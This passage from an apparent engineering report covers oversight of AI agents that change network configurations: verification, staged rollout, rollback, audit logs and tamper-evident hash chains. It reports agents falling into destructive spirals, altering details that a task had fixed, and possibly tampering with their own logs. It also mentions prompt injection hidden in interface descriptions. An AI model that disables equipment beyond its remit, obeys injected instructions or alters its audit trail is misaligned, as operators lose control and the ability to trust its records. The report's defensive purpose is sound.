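where *H* is the set of all headers that could start at *a*, and each *T* is the function of one device along a path. If the result is empty, nothing gets through. Suppose headers had only four bits, and write *x* for a bit that could be 0 or 1. All headers together are *xxxx*. A firewall that drops everything starting with 1 leaves *0xxx*. If the next router forwards only headers ending in 0, then *0xx0* remains, so four of the 16 possible headers arrive. The method needs forwarding tables as its input, so a team that wants to test a proposed routing change still has to predict the new tables first, as Batfish does.

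These computations become slow on very large networks. *RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that Batfish took over an hour to analyse one traffic flow in a network of 3,000 routers and over four hours with 6,000. With 8,000, it ran out of memory on a server with one terabyte. Engineers at that scale use their experience to choose which devices to analyse, and may leave out one that matters. Most companies have far fewer routers and can analyse them all.

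Ding and colleagues also tested whether an agent running GPT-5.4 could predict the paths by looking up only the relevant settings. On generated networks of up to 50,000 routers, it was right in 99.5% of tests with a single change. On a real network, it was right in 92% of cases within a data centre and 73% between two data centres. When several changes affected the same traffic, it often accounted for one and missed another. Such an agent could give a useful early warning where Batfish cannot run, but it is a poor substitute for Batfish elsewhere, since it was wrong in 8% of cases even within a data centre.

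Batfish can also be wrong. Protogeros and colleagues note that verification tools cover a limited set of protocols and model some behaviour inaccurately, so they can miss faults. Batfish will also analyse an outdated configuration if someone has changed a router since its configuration file was last copied. Engineers call this difference between a device's actual and recorded configurations "drift".

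### Trying a change in an emulated copy

An emulator runs router software on ordinary servers and connects the virtual routers with virtual links. Because it can run the vendor's own software, it reproduces quirks that a model might leave out.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to steer traffic among four emulated routers. The agent added a rule that made one route less attractive on a certain port, then later added another for a different route on the same port. The router accepted both commands, but the second rule replaced the first without warning. The agent discovered this only when it inspected the routing tables, and then moved the second rule to another router.

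This works only if the copy resembles the real network. Copying a whole network is expensive, so a team may copy only the devices around the change. The copy also rarely carries close to the real volume of traffic.

### How reliably language models configure networks

Researchers use the same emulators and verification tools to test agents. NetConfArena, published by Liu and colleagues in August 2026, turns exercises from vendor manuals, tutorials and online labs into 96 task templates, covering subjects from basic routing to encrypted tunnels. Each template has five versions with different addresses and device names, for a total of 480 tasks. The agent receives a goal in ordinary language and has 20 turns to read configurations, apply commands and run diagnostics. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves. Four models attempted every task both with and without extended reasoning, which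 made 3,840 runs.

Protogeros and colleagues set a harder problem, giving each model the configuration of a broken network with 20 to 754 devices and up to eight faults. The model had to propose all the repairs in one reply, without testing them. Twabi and colleagues let agents work interactively on five tasks, with 75 runs per model.

| Test | Task | Share of tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
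| Liu and colleagues | Configure a small emulated network | DeepSeek-V4-Pro 85.2%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 79.4%, Qwen3-32B 42.1%, Qwen3-8B 9.4% (better of two settings) |
| Protogeros and colleagues | Repair a broken network in one reply | GPT-5.2 25.5%, Claude 4.5 Opus 24.3%, Gemini 3 Flash 24.2%, GPT-5.1 22.9% |
| Twabi and colleagues | Configure or repair a small emulated network | GPT-5 24.0%, Qwen3-Coder-30b 12.0%, Llama-3.3 6.7%, Qwen3-Coder-Next 5.3% |

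The tasks differ too much to compare the rows directly. The newest models in the table, from the DeepSeek-V4 family, date from April 2026, so current models would probably do better. Still, a success rate of 85% on small, tidy exercises means about one task in seven fails.

Many failed attempts were nearly correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 96% of the individual tests in NetConfArena but completed only 85% of the tasks, because a single failed test fails the whole task. With extended reasoning on, its completion rate fell to 74%. In 7.9% of those runs it submitted without attempting any configuration, typically right after it had sent several actions in one turn and received an error message.

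Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four types. Some agents lacked knowledge of a protocol, some ran diagnostics until they had no turns left, some gave up early, and some changed details that the task had fixed. One agent of the last type replaced the prescribed link addresses with its own scheme, which was consistent but wrong. This type may be the hardest to notice on a real network because the resulting configuration looks consistent. A policy rule that forbids changes to existing addresses would block that agent's change.

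Agents that are struggling can also do damage. Twabi and colleagues looked for "destructive spirals", in which at least three of five consecutive commands remove or disable something, and found that they drove GPT-5's high rate of breakdowns. GPT-5 broke down in some way in 38.7% of its runs, more than the weaker models, which often stopped before they could do much. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores safety after every step because an agent can cut healthy links on the way to the right final state. It tested agents based on the older models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, so the agents' success rates are mainly of historical interest.

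Models with similar success rates can cause different amounts of damage. In the tests by Protogeros and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus completed almost the same share of repairs, but the measure of newly broken behaviour was 8.6% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude. A company choosing a model to make changes without approval should probably give more weight to newly broken behaviour than to the share of repairs completed.

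A verification tool can help an agent break less, but the agent may also repair less. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let agents run the verification tool Batfish while working on the same 231 repair problems. For GPT-5 mini, this cut newly broken behaviour from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the score for restored behaviour also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. The model seems to have become more cautious. Batfish applied the same tests that the researchers used for scoring, but some final configurations still broke working behaviour. This happened because the agent could submit after a failed check or run out of steps, so on a live network a failed check should block the change.

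None of this has much bearing on the 02:14 outage. Liu and colleagues did not test rollback, congestion or delay, and they warn that a configuration could pass their tests and still cause problems outside the task.

### Applying a change in stages and measuring the result

A team can limit the harm from an undetected mistake by applying a change to a few devices first. Bilal and colleagues include this step, called a canary rollout, in their description of how an agent should act, along with conditions that trigger a rollback. A new filter for 200 switches might go to two of them, then to 20, then to the rest, with a pause for measurement each time. The pauses have to be long enough for a fault to appear. For example, a rollout that begins and ends on Sunday will not reveal that the filter blocks a program staff use only on weekdays.

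Staging doesn't help with a single change to a single link, so the agent has to detect any problem by measuring afterwards. Section 4 of Smith and Pai's draft requires the agent to collect new measurements from "the affected resource" and run its fault detection again. The agent must not use stored values, because old data can show a fault as fixed when it isn't. A stale check also contributed to the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. The agent must also bypass its suppression of repeated alarms. By default, it ignores repeats of an alarm for five minutes, so a check after one minute would otherwise miss a fault that was still there.

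At 02:14 the agent could follow these rules and still be wrong, because a disabled link shows no errors. The earlier checks would also have passed. The command was valid, and Batfish would have found a working path over the backup link, because reachability depends on whether a path exists, not on how much traffic it can carry. An emulated copy of the network would have shown the overload only if it carried a realistic 6 Gbit/s of traffic. Asadli and colleagues also say that static analysis cannot diagnose performance faults or short-lived ones.

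A service-level check measures what users get from the network. For the payment system, it would record the share of payment requests that succeed and how long they take, measured from where customers connect. It would also record load and discarded packets on every link that took over traffic. The agent would compare these figures with those from a few minutes before the change and from the same hour on earlier nights. To do this, the agent needs a list of the services that depend on each link or, failing that, a set of test transactions for all the main services.

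Few customers make payments at 02:14, so the check may need test payments to get enough data. If the overload made 10% of payments fail, 20 test payments would all succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the agent would then miss the problem. With one test payment per second for two minutes, the chance of seeing no failure falls to about three in a million. Both figures assume that failures are independent, which is only roughly true when congestion causes them, so spreading the tests over several minutes is safer. A second check when the offices open would find problems that appear only under daytime load.

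### Reversing a change step by step

Rollback returns a device or network to its pre-state, the copy of the affected settings or operating state taken just before the change. A careful sequence combines the draft's rules with a feature of NETCONF, the management protocol:

1. The agent saves the pre-state. Under section 4 of the draft, if it cannot do so, it must leave the network alone and notify a person.
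2. It applies the change provisionally, with a time limit.
3. It runs the service-level check.
4. If the check passes, the agent confirms the change. Otherwise the device restores the earlier configuration.
5. After a reversal, the agent verifies that service has recovered and tells a person what happened.

The provisional change in step 2 is a confirmed commit, which the 2011 NETCONF standard defines as an optional feature. The agent prepares its edits in a separate draft configuration on the device and then commits them with a timer, ten minutes by default. If the device receives no confirmation before the timer runs out, it restores the previous configuration. It also does this if it restarts before then, or if the agent's session ends and the agent hasn't asked for the timer to outlast the session. The device needs no outside instruction to do this, so the feature works even when the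 change has cut off the management connection.

If the agent had used a confirmed commit at 02:14 and confirmed the change only if payments were succeeding, the uplink would have come back by 02:24, 31 minutes before staff noticed anything. A two-minute check could have reversed the change at about 02:16. But an agent that checked only whether the link was disabled would have confirmed the change within seconds, which would have cancelled the automatic rollback.

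Confirmed commit rolls back only the configuration, so it cannot undo a port restart or recover cleared counters. The rollback can also erase edits that someone else made to the device in the meantime, unless the agent locks the configuration first.

On devices without this feature, the agent has to reverse the change itself. Sections 4 and 9 of the draft require this if the target has not improved or has become worse. A problem at "warning" level is enough to trigger a reversal, because waiting for a critical one would let avoidable damage build up. Such a sensitive trigger will sometimes reverse a good change because of an unrelated disturbance. That is harmless for a camera port but less so for an uplink, where every reversal moves traffic again.

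Restoring the faulty uplink would also bring back the packet errors, and the agent might respond by disabling it again. To prevent this cycle, the draft requires the agent to involve a person after a rollback. The agent may not retry the same remedy for the same fault until that person allows it or the fault clears and returns. The operator also needs a rule for conflicting measurements, for example that failing payments outweigh errors on a link.

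### Waiting while routes settle

When a link fails or returns, routers inform one another and recalculate their paths. This reconvergence usually takes seconds but can take minutes, and measurements taken during it can be misleading. An agent that responds to these measurements may disturb a network that was about to recover on its own. Section 4 of the draft therefore requires the agent to suspend its changes when two or more critical routing alarms appear in the same round of measurements, though it keeps monitoring and sending alerts.

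This rule seems to conflict with automatic rollback. The draft defines a remediation action as any change the agent makes in response to an anomaly, which includes a rollback. If the agent's own change causes the instability, the draft both requires and forbids rolling it back. An operator should resolve this beforehand. Exempting the reversal of the agent's latest change seems sensible, because that change is a likely cause. Whatever the rule, a confirmed commit on the device would still revert the change if its timer expired.

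### When rollback fails to restore the network

A saved pre-state becomes less useful as the network changes. Suppose an agent moves a camera from network segment 10 to segment 20, and an hour later an engineer deletes segment 10 because nothing uses it. Reversing the first change would put the camera on a segment that no longer exists. Section 9 of the draft makes such conflicts more likely because it keeps every pre-state for as long as the audit trail, so that an operator can restore it by hand much later. Before any rollback, the agent should compare the current settings with those it left after its change. If they differ, it should stop and ask a person, who may need to reverse the later changes first.

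Restoring settings can also cause a brief outage. Twabi and colleagues describe a set of OSPF commands that first silences every interface and then reactivates one. These commands are harmless on a new router, but on a working router they may briefly break its connections with its neighbours. Applying only the lines that differ from the current configuration is safer than replaying the whole saved section.

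Some actions cannot be rolled back. Section 9 requires developers to mark each action as reversible or irreversible, and the agent must prefer reversible actions and log a warning before taking an irreversible one. The label covers only the setting, so disabling an uplink counts as reversible despite the lost payments. Smith and Pai also want the agent to do nothing and call a person whenever it is uncertain, because they think a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. Their argument is most convincing for irreversible actions, but the agent at 02:14 had no reason to be uncertain about a link with visible errors. Preparation can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. For instance, if a router keeps its old software in a second storage area during an upgrade, an engineer can restart it from the old version.

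## What to record about each change

When an agent acts without approval, nobody writes a ticket, so anyone investigating later has to rely on what software recorded at the time. For the 02:14 change, those records would be spread over several logs.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Device log (syslog) | An instruction turned the uplink off, so the cable did not break | Often which account sent the instruction |
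| Command accounting (TACACS+) | An account entered a command | Whether the command worked |
| NETCONF change notification | Which account changed which part of the configuration | The new value and the reason |
| gNSI accounting | The account, the request and whether the device allowed it | The reason |
| Controller log | Whether the instruction came from an agent, an engineer or a stored policy | What evidence lay behind it |
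| Agent log | The evidence, the prompt and the model's response | Whether the device applied the change |
| Rule check log | Which rules the proposal passed | Whether the rules were good enough |

### Records on the device

Nearly every network device can send short text messages to a central server through a protocol called syslog. A typical message would report the uplink as "administratively down", which means an instruction turned it off. Vendors word these messages differently, and many leave out the account that made the change.

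Network devices can use the TACACS+ protocol to ask a central server whether a user may log in or run a command. They can also use it to report commands to that server, which is called accounting. Under the IETF's specification, a device with command accounting sends a record for every command a user enters. It sends the record when the command starts, so the record alone doesn't prove that the command worked.

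Some network products leave gaps in the log. Extreme Networks' *Commands not supported for TACACS+ accounting* lists commands that some of the company's devices never report through TACACS+, including those that reboot the system, delete a file and download firmware. Fortinet's firewalls have separate settings for reporting logins, configuration changes and commands, so a team that turns on one may wrongly assume it has turned on all three.

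Long commands can also go missing from the log. TACACS+ stores the length of each argument in a single byte, which limits an argument to 255 bytes. BugZero, which republishes vendors' bug reports, describes a fault in which a switch gives the length of a 257-byte argument as 1. The server rejects the malformed record and reports a possible mismatch of shared secrets, which would mislead an engineer looking for the cause. Software probably writes such long arguments more often than people do. Leung and Wang, who document features for the switch maker Arista, list support for long arguments as new in April 2026.

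*Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF) Base Notifications* (Bierman, 2012) defines a message that a device sends when a management session changes its configuration. The message contains the user name, the session number, the part of the configuration that changed and the type of edit, such as "create" or "delete". It has no field for the new value or the reason for the change, and the device may omit the list of edits if it lacks the details. In an example from IP Infusion, a maker of networking software, someone shut down an interface from the command line. The notification lists the user as "root" and the session number as 0, the value for sessions outside NETCONF, which hardly helps identify who made the change. Vendors can add fields, and Nokia's *Example of netconf-config-change notification* includes one for the changed value.

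These notifications cover only the stored configuration, so they can miss a port restart. A separate message reports when a confirmed commit starts, completes or times out. No session causes the reversal after a timeout, so the timeout message contains no user name, and a reader has to match it to the original change.

The most complete device record comes from gNSI, a set of security services that accompanies the gNMI protocol. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, each accounting record can hold the account, its privilege level, the network addresses, the time and the whole command or request. It also shows whether the device permitted the request and, if not, why. Refusals are worth keeping because a series of them may reveal an agent that keeps trying to exceed its permissions. Other fields show when the device shortened a request or no longer stores history as far back as the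 collector requested. Without these flags, a reader could mistake a missing record for proof that nothing happened.

A device may not fill in the field for the whole request, even if the log format has one. In a discussion of gNSI, earies (2023), a contributor who evidently worked on Juniper's device software, wrote that the software logged mostly the name of each request rather than its contents, because full logging uses more resources. Such a log would show that an account edited the configuration at 02:14 but not that it disabled an uplink. Juniper may have improved this since. The contributor also knew of no shipping product that logged commands run in a device's underlying operating system, although another participant said that one platform did. This gap is a good reason to deny agents access to that operating system.

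### Records in the controller and the agent

When an agent works through a controller, the device logs name only the controller's account, so the controller's log has to show whether the instruction came from an agent, an engineer using the web page or a stored policy. Companies should check how long the controller keeps these details. Marvis, for instance, has a two-month limit, so a company that wants a longer record has to export it.

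The agent's own log is the only record of what the model received and what it proposed. It should contain the measurements, the prompt, the response and every tool call (a request the agent made to other software, such as a query for a link's error count). The open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry defines common names for much of this data in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. In one OpenTelemetry example, a tool call has an identifier, a name and arguments, and its result has the same identifier so that software can match the two.

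A record of tool calls is useful partly because it shows what the agent failed to look up. At 02:14 the agent read the error count and confirmed that the backup was up, but did not check how much traffic the backup could carry. The model's stated reasons would be weaker evidence because they may differ from what produced the proposal. Bilal and colleagues treat the sequence of tool calls as something to evaluate in itself. A reviewer can check whether the queries could distinguish between possible causes and whether the results justified the action.

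Standard monitoring may not capture any of this text. OpenTelemetry makes the prompt and the system instructions "opt-in", so a company that keeps the defaults could have the model's name and the length of every exchange but none of its content. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required software that captures prompts to let companies turn this off, with data privacy listed as the first reason. The names may still change, as Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the conventions had moved to their own repository in June and had no official release as of 21 August. A company that adopts them should store the version with each record.

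A log should also record the model's proposal separately from the action the agent carried out, in line with the first requirement of Zhang and colleagues. If the model proposed disabling interface 1/7 and the agent disabled 1/17, a reader with both entries would find the software fault immediately. The rule check should be logged between these two entries, with the values the rules used, because "passed" alone doesn't show that a rule counted healthy links and ignored their capacity.

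### The minimum record in the draft

Section 8 of Smith and Pai's draft requires these items for every action an agent takes:

- the time of execution
- the anomaly that triggered the action, with its type, severity and measured values
- the full prompt and the full response
- the state of the target before the action
- the state of the target afterwards
- the outcome, which is success, failure or rolled back
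- whether the agent acted by itself or a person approved the action

The agent must also log every exchange with the model, including those that lead to no action. For every decision about whether a measurement is abnormal, it must log the value, the detection method and the normal range. The draft recommends notifications before and after each action and whenever a guardrail blocks one. By default, records of anomalies and actions should be kept for at least 365 days, which covers one full cycle of seasonal traffic, though laws or contracts may require longer.

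Full prompts take up far more space than summaries, but they allow checks that summaries don't. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction to the model in an interface description, which the agent then copies into its prompt. Someone reviewing the log later can find that instruction only if the log contains the exact prompt.

But the agent could have met all these requirements at 02:14 and still left a misleading record, because they cover the disabled uplink but not the overloaded backup. A better record would also include measurements from a service-level check.

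The list also has no explicit field for the command or the device's reply. A reader can often work out the command by comparing the states before and after the change, but a port looks the same before and after a restart. A single timestamp is not enough either. Recording the times of detection, decision, execution and verification would show, for instance, whether the agent acted on a measurement that was already ten minutes old.

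Section 8 does not require recording the model version. Companies often request a model by a general name, which the provider can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that responded, such as "gpt-4-0613". If agents suddenly start making strange proposals, the second field may be the only sign that the provider changed the model. Recording a version number for the prompt template also lets a team compare results before and after an edit without reading thousands of prompts.

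The record also needs a field for the policy version, meaning the exact allow list, limits and protected equipment in force at the time of the change. The draft requires an agent to log its full settings when it starts, but it lets operators load new settings without a restart and does not require another log entry when they do. A reader who relied on the last startup entry could then judge a change by rules that no longer applied. The summary of the rules in the prompt cannot replace this field, because the guardrails' copy could differ from it.

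Alternatives that the agent or its rules rejected appear in a record only indirectly. The full text of the model's response includes any that the model wrote there. If a guardrail blocked the first proposal and the agent asked the model again, the draft requires a log of both exchanges but nothing that links them to the eventual action. If the record also listed each rejected option and the reason for rejecting it, a reviewer could see that a rule had excluded a less disruptive fix, which at 02:14 might have been raising the uplink's routing cost.

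### A separate account for each agent

A record that names an account is useful only if few people and programs share that account. Quilbeuf, Claise and colleagues (2024) explain in *External Trace ID for Configuration Tracing* that the user and the time are enough to trace a change if each management program has its own user, but that if every program logs in as the same user, someone has to compare their logs to find out which one acted.

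Many companies have several programs share one service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. Suppose a backup script, a monitoring system and an agent all log in to a switch as "netadmin". The switch's records don't show which of them made a change, and all three get every permission that any of them needs. Changing the password to lock out a misbehaving agent would also stop the backups.

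Each agent should therefore have its own account, with permission only for its allowed actions. Few teams could manage accounts for 200 agents by hand, so a central system should issue the credentials and replace them regularly. Smith and Pai also forbid storing credentials as readable text in configuration files. An agent should use its own account even when an engineer has requested the change, so that the record can show who requested it and which agent made it.

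An account identifies the software but not the person who gave it permission. TinyFish makes the same criticism of OpenTelemetry's fields, which help a developer find the agent's version but do not show an auditor who authorised the agent or under what limits. For a change made without approval, the record could identify the allow-list entry that permitted it, who added that entry and when.

### Joining the records with identifiers and clocks

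A correlation identifier is a value shared by every record of the same incident or change. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defines a widely used format, Trace Context, for requests between web services. Its main parts are a 32-character trace ID, which stays the same as work passes from one program to another, and a 16-character parent ID, which changes at each step. The parent ID identifies the request that led to the current one, so software can reconstruct the order of the steps.

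Gagliano, Rennerskog and colleagues (2026), in *NETCONF Extension to support Trace Context propagation*, add these values to NETCONF messages. With their extension, the 02:14 change would work as follows:

1. The agent creates a trace ID when it detects the errors and adds it to its log and to the model exchange.
2. The rule check writes the same ID next to its result.
3. The agent includes the ID in the NETCONF request that disables the uplink.
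4. The switch stores the ID alongside its own number for the change.

Quilbeuf and colleagues define how a device would do step 4. The switch would also store the name of the program that sent the request. An engineer could read the trace ID and the program's name in the switch's change history, then search that program's log for that ID. If a controller sent the request on behalf of another system, the engineer repeats the search in that system's log. The method also helps when two management systems keep overwriting each other's settings, because each system's log looks normal by itself.

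Both documents are drafts. Gagliano and colleagues' draft is valid until February 2027, while Quilbeuf and colleagues' draft expired in April 2025. Many devices will support neither, but some let a user attach a comment or label to a change, and the trace ID can go there instead.

Engineers designed tracing to find slow or faulty software, and tracing systems often keep only a sample of the traces to save space. At a sampling rate of 1%, the trace of the 02:14 change would probably be missing, so change records need storage that keeps all of them. A trace also covers only one operation, so an incident with a change, a rollback and a second attempt needs an incident number to connect its three traces.

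Identifiers link related records, but a reader also needs reliable times to put them in order. Suppose the switch's clock runs 30 seconds slow. Its log would show the uplink going down before the agent detected errors, and an engineer might conclude that a failing link caused them. Devices normally keep time with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), and the draft bars agents from altering the NTP settings. The monitoring system should raise an alarm when any device's clock drifts by more than, say, a second. TACACS+ accounting has an event type for clock changes, which helps explain a sudden jump in a log's timestamps.

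All records should use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A sample Fortinet log entry gives the local time as 07:04:38 with an offset of minus eight hours, which is 15:04:38 in UTC. TACACS+ uses UTC unless a record specifies another time zone, so the same event can appear eight hours apart in the two logs. Local time can also be ambiguous. In central Europe, for example, 02:14 occurs twice on the October night when the clocks go back.

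### A complete record of the 02:14 change

The record below uses invented names and values that fit the example. The last column shows whether section 8 of the draft requires each field.

| Field | Value | Required by section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and trace ID | INC-4471, 7c1e09b4d2f85a6390ab41ce77d3f218 | No |
| Device and target | Switch sw-12, interface 1/7 (uplink) | Implied |
| Times (UTC), 12 November 2026 | Errors detected 02:14:03, model response 02:14:11, command sent 02:14:12, result checked 02:15:12 | Execution only |
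| Trigger | 5 errors in 100,000 packets over one minute, limit 1 in 1,000,000, severity "warning" | Yes |
| Agent and account | Agent software 3.2, account agent-sw-12 | No |
| Model | Requested "netmodel", response from netmodel-2026-10-14 | No |
| Prompt and response | Full text of both, prompt template 41 | Yes, except the template number |
| Tool calls | Read errors on 1/7, read status of 1/7 and 1/8 (both up) | Only if in the prompt or response |
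| Proposal and stated reason | Disable 1/7 because an optic is failing and a healthy backup exists | Yes, in the response |
| Rejected alternatives | Send an alert only (errors would continue), raise the routing cost (needs approval) | Only if in the response |
| Rule check | Policy 18: on allow list, medium risk, action 1 of 5 this hour and 1 of 3 on this target, passed | No |
| Authority | Allow-list entry 12, added by the network operations manager on 2 September 2026 | No |
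| Approval | None, policy 18 did not require it | Yes |
| Command and reply | Set 1/7 to disabled, switch replied "ok" and numbered the change 20871 | No |
| State before | 1/7 up, carrying 6 of 10 Gbit/s, with a copy of its settings | Yes |
| State after | 1/7 down, no errors | Yes |
| Effects elsewhere | 1/8 went from 0 to 5 Gbit/s, its full capacity, and is discarding packets; no payment test configured | No |
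| Outcome | Resolved, not rolled back | Yes |

The outcome contradicts the row above it because the monitoring system recorded the load on 1/8 but no rule used it. An engineer with the complete record could identify the overload in a minute or two, but one with only the fields that section 8 requires would see a successful repair.

### How much storage the records need

Suppose a company has 1,000 devices with one agent each, and every agent reaches the draft's default limit of five actions an hour:

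$$1{,}000 \times 5 \times 24 = 120{,}000 \text{ records a day}$$

At 50 KB per record, that is 6 GB a day and about 2.2 TB a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The 50 KB figure is an assumption that allows for a prompt of several thousand words and a copy of the affected settings. Storing a large router's whole configuration twice per change could make each record several times larger. These totals also assume that every agent reaches the limit every hour, which would be a more serious problem than storage. At 400 changes a day, the records would take up only 7.3 GB a year.

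The draft's other logging requirements can add much more data. Each agent may consult the model 20 times an hour by default, so 1,000 agents could produce 480,000 exchanges a day, or about 19 GB at 40 KB each, though some of this text also appears in the change records. The draft also requires logging each decision about whether a measurement is abnormal. If each agent tests 100 measurements a minute and logs 200 bytes per test, the company stores almost 29 GB a day, nearly five times as much as for the changes. A sensible compromise is to keep the raw measurements in a compressed database, record which detection settings applied, and write a full entry only when a measurement is abnormal or close to it.

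*How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), from the database vendor Greptime, describes the structure of trace data as a harder problem than its volume. Prompts are long blocks of text and each tool has its own parameters, so neither fits well in ordinary database columns. One solution is to store a short summary of each change in columns and link it to the full text.

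Summaries also help people find the relevant change. At the maximum rate, the agents would make about 3,400 changes in the 41 minutes between the 02:14 change and the first reports of failing payments. An engineer who already suspects the right switch could filter the summaries by device and narrow these to three or four.

### Secrets and personal data

Configurations contain passwords and encryption keys, which often end up in logs. The TACACS+ specification warns that some vendors' devices send passwords and keys in their accounting records. The problem persists, and in September a security advisory from Arista (2026) described faults that could write private keys and passwords to log files on its switches.

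When an agent puts a secret in a prompt, it sends a copy to the model's provider and leaves another in the audit trail. Smith and Pai say operators should keep credentials and customer data out of prompts. The agent should remove secrets before it sends the prompt, not just before it writes the log, so that the log matches what the model received. It can replace each secret with a code that stays the same until the secret changes. Anyone reading the log can then see that a password changed without learning what it was.

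However, a rollback can't restore passwords or other secrets that have been removed from the pre-state. The company could keep a complete, encrypted copy that only the rollback software and a few administrators can access, and give everyone else a copy without the secrets.

Wireless networks also raise privacy problems. An agent that investigates poor reception may include device names such as "Maria's iPhone" in its prompts, along with the access points each phone used. A year of such records could show where an employee was at any hour of the working day. The agent usually only needs to tell phones apart, so a random label would work as well as the name.

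### Decisions not to act

A log that covers only changes omits the times when an agent detected a problem and did nothing. The draft reduces this problem by requiring records of model exchanges and detection decisions even when no action follows. But some inaction would still be poorly recorded. The draft recommends, but does not require, a notification when a guardrail blocks an action, and an agent that ignores repeats of an alarm for five minutes may not count them.

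Suppose the agent noticed at 02:16 that the backup link was discarding packets. Its only permitted remedy was to disable the link, and a rule prevented that because no other uplink was working. An entry for this decision would show the team that the agent had detected the problem 39 minutes before the staff did, but that nobody had told it to notify a person when it had no permitted remedy. Without the entry, the team would conclude that the agent had missed the overload and might spend weeks improving its detection. The entry can be a single line with the measurement, the action the agent considered, the rule that stopped it and the number of repeated alarms.

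## Keeping the record complete and protected from alteration

An engineer who opens the record of the 02:14 change a month later needs to know whether anyone has altered it and whether the agent made other changes that night without logging them. Cryptography can reveal an altered entry but not a change that nobody logged. To find unlogged changes, the engineer can compare the log with the devices, although this won't show whether someone has edited the reasons or approvals in existing entries.

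An attacker might alter a log to hide a break-in, or an employee might alter one to hide a mistake. An agent could also do it by accident, for instance by deleting old files to free disk space. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns log protection to the organisations that deploy agents, so a company shouldn't assume that its vendor is protecting the logs.

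### Linking entries in a hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, called a hash. With a good function such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \parallel X_i)$$

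*X* is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the previous hash and the text are joined.

A toy function shows the effect in numbers small enough to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number representing the entry's text, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. Suppose someone later edits an engineer's approval of the change into the second entry, and the entry's number goes from 45 to 46.

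| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Errors detected on 1/7 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 2. Agent will disable 1/7, no approval | 45 | 92 | 93 |
| 3. Switch replied "ok" | 30 | 74 | 81 |
| 4. No errors on 1/7, resolved | 68 | 86 | 35 |

The second hash, for example, is 7 × 21 + 45 = 192, shortened to 92. If the editor leaves the old hashes unchanged, anyone who recalculates them will find a mismatch at entry 2. But an editor who controls the log can replace the later hashes too, and the chain will look consistent. The final hash will then be 35 instead of 86, which only someone with a separate copy of the original final hash would notice.

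### Keeping evidence out of the agent's reach

The company therefore needs to regularly send the latest hash to someone who does not administer the log, a practice called external anchoring. Mih (2026) calls this recipient a witness in an Internet-Draft. The witness checks that each new hash is consistent with the earlier ones and keeps it. With hourly anchoring, someone could still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries. The company should also send the number of entries, because deleting the newest ones leaves a shorter chain that still passes every check, as Doğru (2026) points out in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*.

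Crosby and Wallach (2009) stress in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that tampering goes undetected unless someone examines the log. A program run by another team could recalculate the chain every night and compare it with the anchored hashes.

Hashes only reveal damage to a record, while write-once storage prevents it by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. The agent's account and the engineers who run the agent should be able to add records but not delete them, shorten the retention period or administer the storage. The hashes are still worth having because write-once storage can have faults.

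*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. Only two of the approaches it surveys made tampering detectable. The ranking is a useful guide, but a hash chain on a disk that the agent administers is weaker in practice than an append-only log run by another team, because the agent's account could rebuild the chain. Speed is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. In the paper's tests, checking an action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas the agent at 02:14 took nine seconds between detecting errors and sending the command.

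### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To prove that one entry in a hash chain is unchanged, a company must also supply data for every later entry. This hardly matters at 400 changes a day, because an ordinary computer can recalculate a year's chain in minutes. A Merkle tree is better for larger logs, or when an auditor shouldn't read the other entries.

The tree combines hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root. For the four entries above, with *h₁* to *h₄* as the hashes of the individual entries:

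$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \parallel h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \parallel h_4), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \parallel h_{34})$$

Suppose an auditor holds only the root and wants to check entry 2. The company supplies the entry and two hashes, *h₁* and *h₃₄*. The auditor then:

1. hashes the entry to get *h₂*
2. combines it with *h₁* to get *h₁₂*
3. combines that with *h₃₄* and compares the result with the root.

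If someone has altered entry 2 to show that an engineer approved the change, the result will not match. The two hashes form an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) hashes. A thousand devices making a combined maximum of 120,000 changes a day would produce 43.8 million entries a year, and a proof for any of them would need at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach tested a more elaborate tree on a log of 80 million events. Their proofs took about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain.

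Their tree can also prove that a newer version of the log contains all of an older version unchanged. This lets an auditor and a customer detect that an operator has shown them different histories, provided they compare the roots they received.

### Public logs and signed receipts

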